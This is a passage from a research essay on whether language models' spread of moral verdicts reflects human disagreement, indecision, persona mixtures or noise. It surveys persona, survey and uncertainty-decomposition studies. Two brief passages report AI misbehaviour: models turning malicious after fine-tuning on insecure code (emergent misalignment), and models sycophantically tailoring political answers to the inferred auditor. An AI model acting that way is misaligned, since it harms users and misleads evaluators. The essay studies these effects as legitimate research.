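For the United States, the models beat the equal-shares baseline by 0.092 to 0.106. For Mongolia, they beat it by only 0.012 to 0.025, about as little as for Myanmar, which is near the bottom of the ranking. These prompts didn't name a country either, so each model's same set of estimates was used for all three. Mongolia's high score is therefore poor evidence that a model knows what Mongolians think.

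Studies of moral verdicts need the same check, because a model that estimated an even split on every dilemma would do well on the most divisive ones. Narrow sampled verdicts, by contrast, do best where people agree, as in the comparison with Reddit judgments. GPT-5's estimates in the 144 moral scenarios pass a rough version of this check. Equal shares for all nine ratings would be at least 0.4 away from a bell curve with the participants' typical standard deviation, while GPT-5's estimated proportions were 0.27 away from the human ratings. Its sampled ratings were 0.54 away, so they may have been no better than equal shares.

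Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, weighted to keep the model's most likely answer and most of the shape of its estimate. Across six models, this raised agreement with the most likely answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent but increased the distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. OLMo's ranking of Mongolia also fell from second to tenth. The mixture may be useful for simulating surveys, but it hides the difference between verdicts and estimates that we need to explain.

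### Training can reverse the gap

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that training affects the gap, though it used economic games and personality questionnaires instead of moral verdicts. Most general-purpose models described the human distribution better than they reproduced it through repeated answers. On opening moves in the games, with choices scaled from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5's earth mover's distance from the human distribution was 26.7 when it was sampled and 8.9 when it wrote out the distribution. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the distances were 21.3 and 5.4.

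Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern. Its distance was 16.9 when sampled and 32.3 when it wrote out the distribution. Across the benchmark, it ranked second at reproducing human distributions and last at describing them. Its sampled answers had 93 percent of the human standard deviation on average, while those of the leading general-purpose models had 53 to 70 percent.

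The researchers also fine-tuned two chat models on about 649,000 examples, mostly of individual people's choices and survey answers. The models' performance on distributions improved by 46 to 63 percent, while their predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. Training on one person's answer at a time can evidently widen the spread of a model's sampled answers, as the argument from pre-training predicts. A narrow spread may therefore reflect a model's latest training more than whether it has a settled opinion.

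### What follows from a gap

When a model's sampled verdicts are far from its own estimate of how people divide, the verdicts are not its best estimate of human disagreement. For the chat models in these studies, this gap is strong evidence against the simplest contestedness reading, in which a model looks up the human split and samples from it. The gap also counts against a mixture of simulated speakers weighted to match the general population, but not against a mixture dominated by a few kinds of speaker.

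A model's verdicts can differ from its estimate of human opinion without expressing its own credence. In the first section's example, a slight preference for "wrong" in post-training turned a 60/40 split into 97/3. If people also divide 60/40, the model's estimate of how they divide can stay at that figure, because raters who prefer a condemning answer have no reason to penalize an accurate statement about public opinion. The verdicts and the estimate would then differ by 37 percentage points, and this gap doesn't require the model to have a credence of 0.97 that animal testing is wrong.

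Other processes can produce the same two figures. The agent with a credence of 0.6 who says "wrong" every time may still correctly report that people split 60/40. A model that randomises as badly as those in the coin test could also turn a 60/40 distribution into a much narrower spread of verdicts.

A defender of the contestedness reading can also reply that the two figures describe different populations. The verdicts may reflect people who wrote about animal testing online, while the estimates draw on news reports of representative polls. If 80 percent of those writers condemn animal testing and the public is evenly divided, an 80/20 spread of verdicts would still reflect human disagreement, even though the model estimates a 50/50 split. To test this reply, researchers would need to find a population that divides the same way as the verdicts across many questions. Otherwise, a defender could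 claim that almost any spread matches some unnamed group.

Cases where the model's verdicts are more divided than its estimate of human opinion would be more informative. Suppose a model estimates that 95 percent of people condemn an act but condemns it only 60 percent of the time itself. Post-training could produce this split only by favouring the minority verdict, and by just enough to reduce the odds of condemnation from 19 to 1.5. That might happen on one question but would be unlikely on many. Indecision and noise would be better explanations, and changing the wording and the order of the options could help to separate them. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees are therefore worth including, although most research focuses on divisive ones.

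A close match between verdicts and estimates would not prove the contestedness reading either. A model might be undecided about the same questions that divide people, as the participants in the kidney study were. It might also base its estimate of other people's views on its own leaning, so the two would match.

### A more decisive experiment

These experiments used chat models that had already been post-trained, so the results can't show what the models' verdicts were like before post-training. A better experiment would give all three prompts to a base model and to the post-trained model made from it.

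The questions should be new, so that neither model can recall a published poll. Researchers would write several hundred, including some on which they expect nearly everyone to agree, and put them to a representative sample of a stated population. Asking each participant the same questions twice would help separate disagreement between people from each person's own indecision.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each prompt would need to be a document for the model to continue. One prompt could be an interview with a randomly chosen member of the public that stops just before the answer, and another could be a survey report that stops just before the percentages. For the verdict prompt, both models could continue the same dialogue, starting where the Assistant is about to reply. Researchers should read the answer probabilities directly where possible and average them over both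 orders of the options.

The experiment also needs a measure of how well each model can sample from a distribution it knows. Researchers could describe a town where a stated share of residents condemns an invented practice, and tell the model to answer as a random resident. Varying the share from 5 to 95 percent would allow them to fit a line:

log-odds of the sampled answer = a + b × log-odds of the stated share

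A model that samples faithfully has an a of 0 and a b of 1. If a is 0 and b is 3, a stated split of 60/40 becomes 77/23. Suppose the same model estimates that 60 percent of people consider animal testing wrong. If it answers "wrong" 77 percent of the time when asked to answer as a random person, its poor sampling fully explains the difference between 60 and 77. If it answers "wrong" 97 percent of the time when giving its own verdict, something else must explain the difference between 77 and 97.

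The readings predict different changes between the two versions of the model:

| Reading | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Contestedness | Verdicts match the estimate once we correct for poor sampling | They still match |
| Mixture narrowed by training | Verdicts roughly match the estimate if the writers resemble the population | Verdicts move towards the answers that raters preferred, while the estimate stays much the same |
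| Indecision | No clear prediction, since the Assistant isn't yet established | Verdicts spread most where the reasons are balanced, including on questions where people agree |
| Noise | Verdicts change with the format | Verdicts still change with the format, perhaps in a different direction |

Testing the prediction for indecision requires a measure, independent of the verdicts, of how balanced the reasons are. People could, for example, rate the strength of the arguments on each side without saying which side they support.

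If the verdicts narrowed after post-training while the estimates of human disagreement stayed the same, this would show that training had changed the verdicts, but not whether the Assistant had acquired a settled view or just a habit of choosing one answer. A settled view about animal testing should also affect its advice to someone deciding whether to work in a testing laboratory, whereas a habit learned from short answers might not.

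## Conditioning on personas to find where the variation lies

A researcher can describe a speaker in the prompt, such as a vegan nurse or a cattle farmer, and ask that persona about animal testing in many separate conversations. This is the closest one can come to questioning the same simulated speaker twice. The description keeps the speaker the same each time, and the model can't repeat an earlier verdict just to stay consistent, because none appears in the text.

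With many personas and repeated answers from each, the variance of the verdicts splits into two parts, as it did for the participants in the kidney study:

total variance = average variance within personas + variance of the persona means

The first part shows how much each persona wavers, and the second shows how far the personas differ from one another.

On the mixture reading, naming the speaker removes most of the doubt about who is talking, so each persona's verdicts should vary less than the model's do without a persona, and most of the variance should lie between personas. On the indecision reading, the Assistant wavers because the reasons are balanced, and they would probably stay balanced in any role that doesn't settle the matter. The vegan nurse would condemn animal testing, but a persona known only as a retired plumber should waver about as much as the Assistant does. On the contestedness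 reading, the model gives each persona the split it has learned for people of that kind, so the variance within a persona should depend on how divided that group is. Noise would pull every persona towards the same word or position, so their averages would be close together.

Variance within a persona isn't always indecision. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a few traits leave most of a person unspecified. Two conversations with "a retired plumber" may produce two different plumbers, each with firm views. In an ideal mixture, more detailed descriptions should therefore reduce the average variance within personas, or at least not increase it, as long as each detail is as common among the personas as it is among the speakers.

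### One hundred personas and 30 moral questions

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports this experiment on 15 chat models from six families, including Claude and GPT. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 questions ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and the other half ask how much the respondent agrees with a moral statement, all on a scale from 0 to 5.

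The 100 personas came from an existing collection and included "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each persona answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, with only one question per prompt. That made 30,000 requests for each model. Costa and colleagues summarised the answers with two indices:

robustness R = 1 / (average standard deviation of one persona's ratings of one question)

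susceptibility S = average, over the questions, of the standard deviation of the persona means

The table shows eight of the models. The middle column is 1/R, the average standard deviation within a persona in rating points.

| Model | R | Within a persona | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
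| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

The most robust model was about 33 times as robust as the least. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.009. Ten whole-number ratings that aren't all the same have a standard deviation of at least 0.316, so the model's ratings varied for no more than about 3 percent of the combinations of persona and question. Susceptibility differed much less across models, with the highest value 1.6 times the lowest. The two indices were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03).

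Model family accounted for nearly all the variation in robustness (η² = 0.963, where 1 would be all of it). It accounted for about half the variation in susceptibility (η² = 0.539), but that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines how steady a persona is, since developers post-train their models differently. They think pre-training mainly determines how far personas differ, since all developers start from similar text.

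### What a low temperature does to the split

In these results, the personas differ from one another much more than each differs from itself, but this is not clear evidence that the model simulates confident speakers. At a temperature of 0.1, the software raises each probability to the tenth power, which shrinks the variation within personas whatever its source.

Suppose that at temperature 1, half the personas call animal testing wrong 60 percent of the time and the other half do so 40 percent of the time. The total variance is 0.25, and 96 percent of it lies within personas. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the first group say "wrong" 98 percent of the time and the second group 2 percent. Now 93 percent of the variance lies between personas, so personas that were each close to undecided appear to disagree firmly.

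For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also read the rating probabilities directly and recalculated both indices at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. Robustness fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed more moderately. The models stayed in the same order of robustness, so the choice of a temperature of 0.1 affects the amount of variation within personas but not the comparisons between models.

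The two indices also can't be added to give the total, because they are averages of standard deviations, and only variances add up. Squaring the indices doesn't fully fix this. If half the ratings have a standard deviation of 0 and half have 1, the square of the average is 0.25, but the average variance is 0.5. For DeepSeek V3, squaring the published figures attributes 84 percent of the variance to differences between personas. If its variation within personas came entirely from questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other answers never changed, that share would be 76 percent. An exact split requires the individual ratings, which Costa and colleagues have published.

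### Whether pre-training determines how far personas differ

Grouping models by family can't separate the effects of the two stages of training, because each developer usually does both. With only 15 models, the test for susceptibility was also weak. Shuffling the models among the six families at random would give an average η² of 0.36. The observed value was 0.539, so there may be a real family effect that the test was too small to detect.

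Comparing models before and after post-training is more informative. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for seven pairs of small open models in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how far the log-odds of an answer moved on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model.

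Some of that growth could come from post-training making every answer more extreme, which would enlarge all the effects in the same proportion. But in OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects and weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question, which a proportional increase doesn't explain. Post-training can therefore change which attributes matter as well as how much personas differ.

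Further training can also change susceptibility in the Moral Foundations test itself. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on insecure code, the training mentioned earlier that can make the Assistant malicious, and repeated the test with the same 100 personas. Robustness fell by 75 percent on average, and by 60 percent in a control group fine-tuned on secure code, which supports the view that robustness depends on later training. But susceptibility also rose by 70 percent after training on insecure code. That increase was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the original 15 models, so pre-training doesn't permanently set susceptibility.

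The personas in those models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o's share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 percent, compared with 48 percent in the control group. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the model gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping them consistent. In the final layer of the one Qwen model they examined internally, the variation between personas covered about 10 percent fewer effective dimensions than before the training. High variance between personas can therefore come from cruder characters rather than better developed ones. Each kind of training had only one run, so the internal result needs repeating.

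### Playing a character on request

So far, the researcher has supplied the persona behind every answer. A model's ability to play both a confident critic and a confident defender of animal testing doesn't show that such characters produce the spread in its verdicts when no persona is supplied. An undecided teacher can write a convincing speech for either side of a school debate. If we ask her for 60 speeches against animal testing and 40 in favour, the speeches will split 60/40, with no variance within either assignment, and we will have learned nothing about her own view.

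The variance between personas also depends on which personas are on the list. For the same model, it is 0.25 with equal numbers of confident critics and defenders, and 0.09 with 90 critics and 10 defenders. A persona prompt gives one speaker nearly all the weight in the mixture formula, so it can't reveal the weights the model uses when a prompt doesn't specify a speaker.

A reconstruction test would estimate those weights. It asks whether we can rebuild the model's answers without a persona from its answers with personas:

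p(verdict | no persona, question) ≈ Σ wₖ × p(verdict | persona k, question), summed over the personas

The weights wₖ can't be negative and must add up to one. Researchers would fit them on one set of questions, then use the same weights to predict the no-persona answers to new questions. If the weights could change from question to question, the test would be useless, because some mix of a critic and a defender can reproduce any split on a single question.

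Averages that Costa and colleagues report across their 15 models show how fixed weights constrain the answer. Without a persona, the average rating for authority was 2.55. One persona gave 4.58 and another gave 1.64, so a weight of 31 percent on the first and 69 percent on the second reproduces 2.55. The same weights predict 2.07 for purity, close to the actual 1.95, but 3.54 for fairness, well below the actual 4.41. Both personas rated fairness lower than the models did without a persona, so no weighting of these two can reproduce that rating. With 100 personas, a good fit is much easier to find, which is why the new questions matter.

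The test needs a few safeguards:

- **Use temperature 1.** Suppose the no-persona split is a mixture of certain speakers at 60/40. A temperature of 0.1 turns it into 98/2 but leaves each certain speaker unchanged, so their weighted sum is still 60/40. A true mixture would then fail the test.
- **Use hundreds of questions.** Thirty questions with six possible ratings supply 150 independent probabilities to estimate 99 free weights, which leaves little to check the fit.
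- **Leave the Assistant off the list.** A persona such as "a helpful AI system" would take all the weight and fit almost perfectly without explaining anything.
- **Compare simpler explanations.** The mixture should predict new questions better than the best single persona does, and better than an even split or a constant pull towards one option.

If the fit held up, researchers could use the fitted weights to divide the no-persona variance into its two parts, and the result would no longer depend on how many critics and defenders they had put on the list. No set of weights would work if the no-persona answers fell outside the range of the personas' answers. For instance, if 100 personas each condemned an act at least 90 percent of the time, no weighted average of them could match a model that condemned it 60 percent of the time without a persona.

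Even an excellent fit wouldn't prove that the model draws on separate speakers, since an undecided agent could have the same probabilities on every question. The weights should also predict pairs of answers within a conversation, such as how often the model condemns both animal testing and fur. This test would still need the controls for consistency described earlier.

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, have already developed much of what the reconstruction test needs. Their method gives each persona a weight, draws one at random and has the model answer as that persona. They trained the weights to match human reviews and news articles, and the generated text was closer to the human text than the output of earlier prompting methods. The reconstruction test would have to match the model's own unprompted answers instead.

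Bui and colleagues also let the weights depend on the input, because an art-house film attracts more reviews from critics than an action film does. A defender of the mixture reading could likewise argue that different people write about foie gras than about tax evasion. This is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute. One compromise is to let the weights depend on a few features of the question, such as its topic, and to fix that relationship before looking at the new questions.

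Zhou and colleagues' results show how hard such a check can be to pass. They fitted a related statistical model, which described how post-training rescales the effect of each attribute, on 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones. In two of the seven pairs, it clearly predicted better than a single multiplier for all attributes. But when they reworded the prompts, new estimates of the rescaling worked better than the old ones in all six pairs they tested. If mixture weights behaved the same way, a set of weights would describe a language model under one prompt rather than its general stock of speakers.

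Even without a persona in the prompt, a model may be answering for the kind of person it expects to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models' default political answers were almost identical to their answers under a student persona and close to those for a retiree or an "ordinary American". A conservative cue moved the answers about 13 times as far as any of these. The reconstruction should therefore be repeated with different descriptions of the user.

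### Where the Assistant lies among the personas

Some evidence about the weights comes from the models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded their average internal activity in each role. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant lay near that second end, 3 percent of the way in from the most extreme role. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions.

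If the default activity were an average over these roles, those lying 30 percent or more of the way along could have at most 10 percent of the weight, since that much would account for the whole 3 percent. This is evidence against a broad mixture of everyone the model can play. The default could still be a mixture of consultants, reviewers and similar professionals, who could disagree about animal testing.

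### Whether assigned personas differ as people do

The reconstruction test depends on how well the model simulates the personas. If it plays them as stereotypes, the fit might fail because the persona prompts produce the wrong speakers rather than because the unprompted spread comes from something else.

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares personas with the real groups they describe. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. For each group, Kim and colleagues measured nine preferences, such as sparing the young or sparing more lives, and calculated the distance between opposite groups.

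| Groups compared | People | GPT-4o personas |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Very religious and not religious | 0.08 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o exaggerated political differences fourfold and almost erased age differences. The total variance between its personas might still look realistic, because the two errors partly cancel out.

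The pattern differs between sets of questions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes, and asked about 131 everyday dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's moral ratings. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 dilemmas from everyday relationships, with 500 simpler personas and four larger models, and found that ideology and personality had the strongest effects. These findings are compatible, since an attribute can have a reliable effect and still explain very little of the variance. The political attribute may also have less influence in a long persona description, and real people's ideology may have little to do with how they judge family quarrels. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so we can't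 say whether 0.5 percent is lower than it would be among people.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether human groups that disagree more also differ more when simulated as personas. They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religiosity, and correlated the distance between each pair of human groups with the distance between the matching personas. On the Moral Machine, the correlation was about −0.30 for a large Llama model. The highest correlation in any of their three domains was only 0.30, for a Qwen base model on political opinions.

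A negative correlation is surprising, but the study's design may partly explain the weak result. The researchers selected pairs of groups with large human differences. This narrows the range of differences the personas could track, which lowers the correlation even for a good simulator. It also favours pairs whose differences were large by chance, particularly when defining groups by four attributes leaves few people in each. A random sample of pairs would give a fairer test.

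The effect of adding detail to personas also departed from what an ideal mixture predicts. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues added education, decision style and background to personas defined by age and gender, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell from 14.4 to 5.9 in one Qwen model. The drop was much larger in post-trained models than in their base models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that adding life stories to personas mostly made their survey answers less consistent. By contrast, knowing more about a real person should make their answers easier to predict.

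Bang and colleagues applied the variance split to American surveys about policy and, in one case, abortion and sexual morality. The share of variance between personas is also the correlation we would expect if each persona answered twice, so they could compare it with the correlation for people who had taken the same survey twice. Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and adding life stories all made the simulated public look more varied. On a Qwen model, however, these personas were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as people. When the researchers forced the personas to be more consistent, the personas' opinions again divided rigidly by party. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in the standard personas as in people. Persona prompts can thus produce too much variation within each persona and make party account for too much of the variation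 between personas.

Assigned personas also show the habits of the model that plays them. In Liu, Song and colleagues' experiment, people were divided evenly over who was to blame in each dilemma. Without a persona, GPT-4o leaned towards blaming the narrator, and so did every group of personas it played. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the model's influence from the persona's by having different models play the same personas in a simulated social network. A classifier identified the model from the wording of its posts 92 percent of the time, but the persona only 33 percent of the time. When four models shared a network, the choice of model explained 31.7 percent of the variance in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the persona explained 5.6 percent.

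That experiment measured popularity, not moral verdicts, but its design would suit moral questions. If several models answered as the same 100 personas, researchers could separate the effect of the persona descriptions from the effect of the model. A lean shared by all of one model's personas is poor evidence of 100 independent speakers. It could come from the Assistant's own view or from a bias in the format, and reversing the options would help detect the latter.

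Prompting with a persona can also hide variation if the model always gives the most likely answer for that persona's group. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* reports that single choices pooled from separately prompted characters collapsed onto one answer in 85 percent of cases. The profiles used in Dynamic Moral Profiling reproduced human splits much better, but they contained values taken from people's own explanations. Including morally relevant values in a description may therefore matter more than including a job, an age or a hobby.

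### Base models as explicit mixtures

Many of these problems might disappear in a base model. Kang and colleagues describe base models as persona mixture models, using the mixture formula from earlier except that the hidden speaker includes passing states, such as emotions and goals, as well as lasting traits. They argue that post-training makes personality largely independent of the conversation, so a chat model no longer behaves like a mixture of human speakers.

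One study tested seven base models and the chat models made from them on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. Each model continued the human side of the conversation. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, as we would expect if they had learned how people write. The chat models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well.

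This is good evidence that post-training moves a model away from the distribution of human conversation. It is weaker evidence for a mixture of speakers, because a model could match the overall distribution of replies without keeping any speaker consistent. The conversations also weren't moral surveys. Running the reconstruction test on the base and chat versions of a model would be a more direct test. The base model could continue interviews that each begin with a sample of the speaker's writing, which Kang and colleagues found was enough to establish a persona. If the fitted weights predicted new verdicts and pairs of verdicts for the base model but not for the chat model, the chat model's remaining spread would need another explanation.

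## Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in an outcome that would remain even if the predictor knew its distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's ignorance, and more knowledge could remove it. Someone rolling a die they know to be fair has only aleatoric uncertainty about the result. If they suspect the die is loaded but don't know which way, they have epistemic uncertainty too.

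The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have no meaning here until we specify what the model is predicting, which we can call the target. Suppose a model calls animal testing wrong in 60 of 100 conversations. Even if we knew whether this spread reflected human disagreement or the model's own indecision, we couldn't call it aleatoric in the first case or epistemic in the second without specifying the target.

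### How the target changes the labels

Suppose a model knows that exactly 60 percent of American adults consider animal testing wrong. If the target is the verdict of one adult picked at random, the model's uncertainty is 0.971 bits, all of it aleatoric, because knowing the share doesn't reveal who will be picked. If the target is whether animal testing really is wrong, the division among Americans is not aleatoric uncertainty, because no random draw decides the answer. The division may still be evidence that the question is difficult, just as a split among doctors suggests that a diagnosis is difficult even though their opinions don't determine whether the patient has the disease.

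| Target | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict of a randomly chosen American | How evenly Americans divide | Not knowing how they divide |
| The share of Americans who would say "wrong" | None | Not knowing how they divide |
| Whether animal testing is wrong | None, if the question has a definite answer | Any doubt about the answer |
| The model's next verdict, with a researcher as the predictor | The spread of the model's verdicts | Not knowing the model's probabilities |

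In the last row, reading the token probabilities directly would remove the researcher's ignorance of how likely each verdict is, but the researcher still wouldn't know why the model's verdicts vary.

The target also affects when epistemic uncertainty should lead a model to consult a person. A model that has the poll results would never need to consult anyone to predict a random American's verdict on animal testing, but it might need to every time if the target is the moral truth.

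### What realists and anti-realists would count as reducible

Whether moral truth is a sensible target depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, doubt about whether animal testing is wrong is ignorance, so it is epistemic. It may not be reducible in practice, because nobody may ever find a way to settle the question. A realist can also hold that "wrong" is vague and that some borderline cases have no definite answer, in which case doubt about them would be neither ignorance nor chance.

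Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but they disagree about what remains to be learned:

- Subjectivists think that "animal testing is wrong" reports the speaker's own attitudes. We can reduce our uncertainty by learning more about those attitudes, provided the speaker has any. If the Assistant has none about animal testing, there is nothing to discover.
- Expressivists think that the sentence expresses disapproval and doesn't describe a fact. Being undecided then means not having settled on an attitude. Reflection might settle it, though not by uncovering a hidden answer. Some expressivists still find room for talk of moral truth and error.
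- Error theorists think that moral claims try to describe facts that don't exist, so every claim that something is wrong is false. On their view, the question has an answer already, and the same one for every act.

An anti-realist might therefore prefer a target such as the verdicts of a specified population or what a particular person would think after long reflection. A realist can object that a whole population might be mistaken.

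All of these views allow for ignorance about non-moral facts, such as how much pain an experiment causes or whether cell cultures could replace it. Researchers could supply such facts and measure how much a model's spread of verdicts narrows. This would identify some reducible uncertainty without settling the metaethical dispute.

### The entropy formula

The usual way of calculating the two parts starts with several members, each of which gives its own probability for every answer. The total entropy is the entropy of their average prediction, and it splits exactly:

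total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the verdict, on average, by finding out which member gave it. If all the members give the same probabilities, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose one member says "wrong" with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.286 bits, which leaves 0.714 bits of mutual information. If both members say "wrong" with probability 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

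In the standard application, the members are neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the networks disagree, the data don't determine the prediction, so researchers call the mutual information epistemic. They call the average entropy aleatoric because, if every network had learned the true distribution, the networks would all agree and their average entropy would equal the entropy of that distribution.

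The members could instead be personas, such as a vegan nurse at 0.95 and a cattle farmer at 0.05. The calculation is the same, but the 0.714 bits now measure disagreement between two speakers. If the target is the verdict of a randomly chosen persona, those bits are aleatoric uncertainty.

Published methods differ in the same way. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases of a question as the members and calls the differences between them epistemic. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses clarifications of the question and calls the differences aleatoric. We therefore need to know what a paper used as members before we can interpret the "epistemic uncertainty" it reports for a model on a moral question.

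The relative size of the two parts also depends on the measure of uncertainty. In the crowd whose speakers have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, differences between speakers make up 62.5 percent of the variance but only 52 percent of the entropy (0.502 of 0.971 bits).

### Why one model's spread counts as aleatoric by default

A single fixed model is an ensemble with one member. No predictions can differ between members, so the mutual information is zero and the average entropy equals the total. The formula therefore assigns all 0.971 bits of a 60/40 spread to the aleatoric part, whatever produced the spread.

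The same happens when a model lacks knowledge. If it guesses between two possible capitals of an obscure province, the formula assigns it no epistemic uncertainty. Yet *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explicitly classes an even spread as epistemic when it comes from the model not knowing the answer. The formula labels a single model's uncertainty aleatoric because there are no other ensemble members to compare it with, so the label is no evidence that the model has learned how people disagree.

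Other ensemble members are hard to get because training several large models is prohibitively expensive. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information between a language model's answers and its parameters. As a cheaper substitute, Hou and colleagues gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated each set as a member. The aleatoric part should have been larger for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, but it averaged 0.13 for both.

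Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, made five versions of each of two open models by training small sets of additional weights with different random seeds. Disagreement among the five versions was no better than chance at predicting wrong answers to trivia questions (0.499 and 0.498, where 0.5 is chance). Disagreement between answers to paraphrased questions was a much better predictor, at 0.705 and 0.761. The five versions shared almost all their weights, so they may have been too similar for their disagreement to reveal gaps in the original model's knowledge.

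Even a proper ensemble would leave the main question open. Suppose ten base models, trained from different starting points on the same text, all split 60/40 on animal testing. The mutual information would be zero, which would show that training on this text reliably produces the split. But the models could have learned either a mixture of speakers or the share of people who condemn the practice.

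An ensemble of post-trained models could be more informative. If half the training runs produced a model that said "wrong" 95 percent of the time and half produced one that said it 5 percent of the time, each model would look decided. But the mutual information between the verdict and the training run would be 0.714 bits, which means the verdict would depend heavily on chance differences in training.

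### Dropout and the Moral Machine

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy formula to moral verdicts. They tested 32 open models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas covered nine dimensions, such as young or old, more people or fewer, and humans or pets, with 1,000 scenarios for each. The researchers started every reply with the word "Case" and read the probabilities that the model would continue with "1" or "2".

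Kwon and colleagues then repeated the test with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Dropout is usually a training technique, but they applied it while the models were answering, at rates of 5 and 10 percent. Total entropy and mutual information both rose significantly, while the average entropy stayed about the same.

The researchers used another 10,000 scenarios to compare the models with people. They estimated how strongly each of the nine attributes affected whom a model spared, then measured the distance between these effects and the human ones. At 10 percent dropout, 24 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one didn't change. The average distance fell from about 1.30 to 1.16. Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to move closer.

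The members in these equations are scenarios. For each dimension, the calculation is

total entropy = entropy of (average of p over scenarios)

average entropy = average over scenarios of (entropy of p)

where p is the model's probability for one of the two options in a given scenario. The mutual information is the difference between the two, and it measures how much the model's verdict depends on the scenario. Kwon and colleagues describe it that way themselves. It would be a mistake to read it as epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, because it doesn't measure ignorance about any particular case.

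A model that chose "Case 1" with probability 0.95 in half the scenarios and 0.05 in the other half would have 0.714 bits of mutual information, although it was nearly certain every time. A model split 50/50 in every scenario would have none. The mutual information also depends on how the answers are coded. Suppose a model always spares the younger group, which appears equally often in Case 1 and Case 2. The mutual information is 1 bit if p is the probability of "Case 1", but 0 if p is the probability of sparing the young.

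Kwon and colleagues conclude from their dropout experiment that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human judgment. But the models' hesitation within a scenario, which the average entropy measures, didn't change on average. Their verdicts became more varied from one scenario to the next, which could have happened in at least two ways. Dropout may have weakened a tendency to choose the same case number regardless of who was in the road. Or, if the researchers ran each scenario only once, dropout may have randomly pushed the answer one way in some scenarios and the other way in others, and the formula would count that noise as dependence on the scenario.

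To measure something closer to epistemic uncertainty, researchers could run the same scenario many times, with different parts of the network switched off each time. These versions of the model would then be the ensemble members, and the mutual information would measure how much they disagreed about that scenario.

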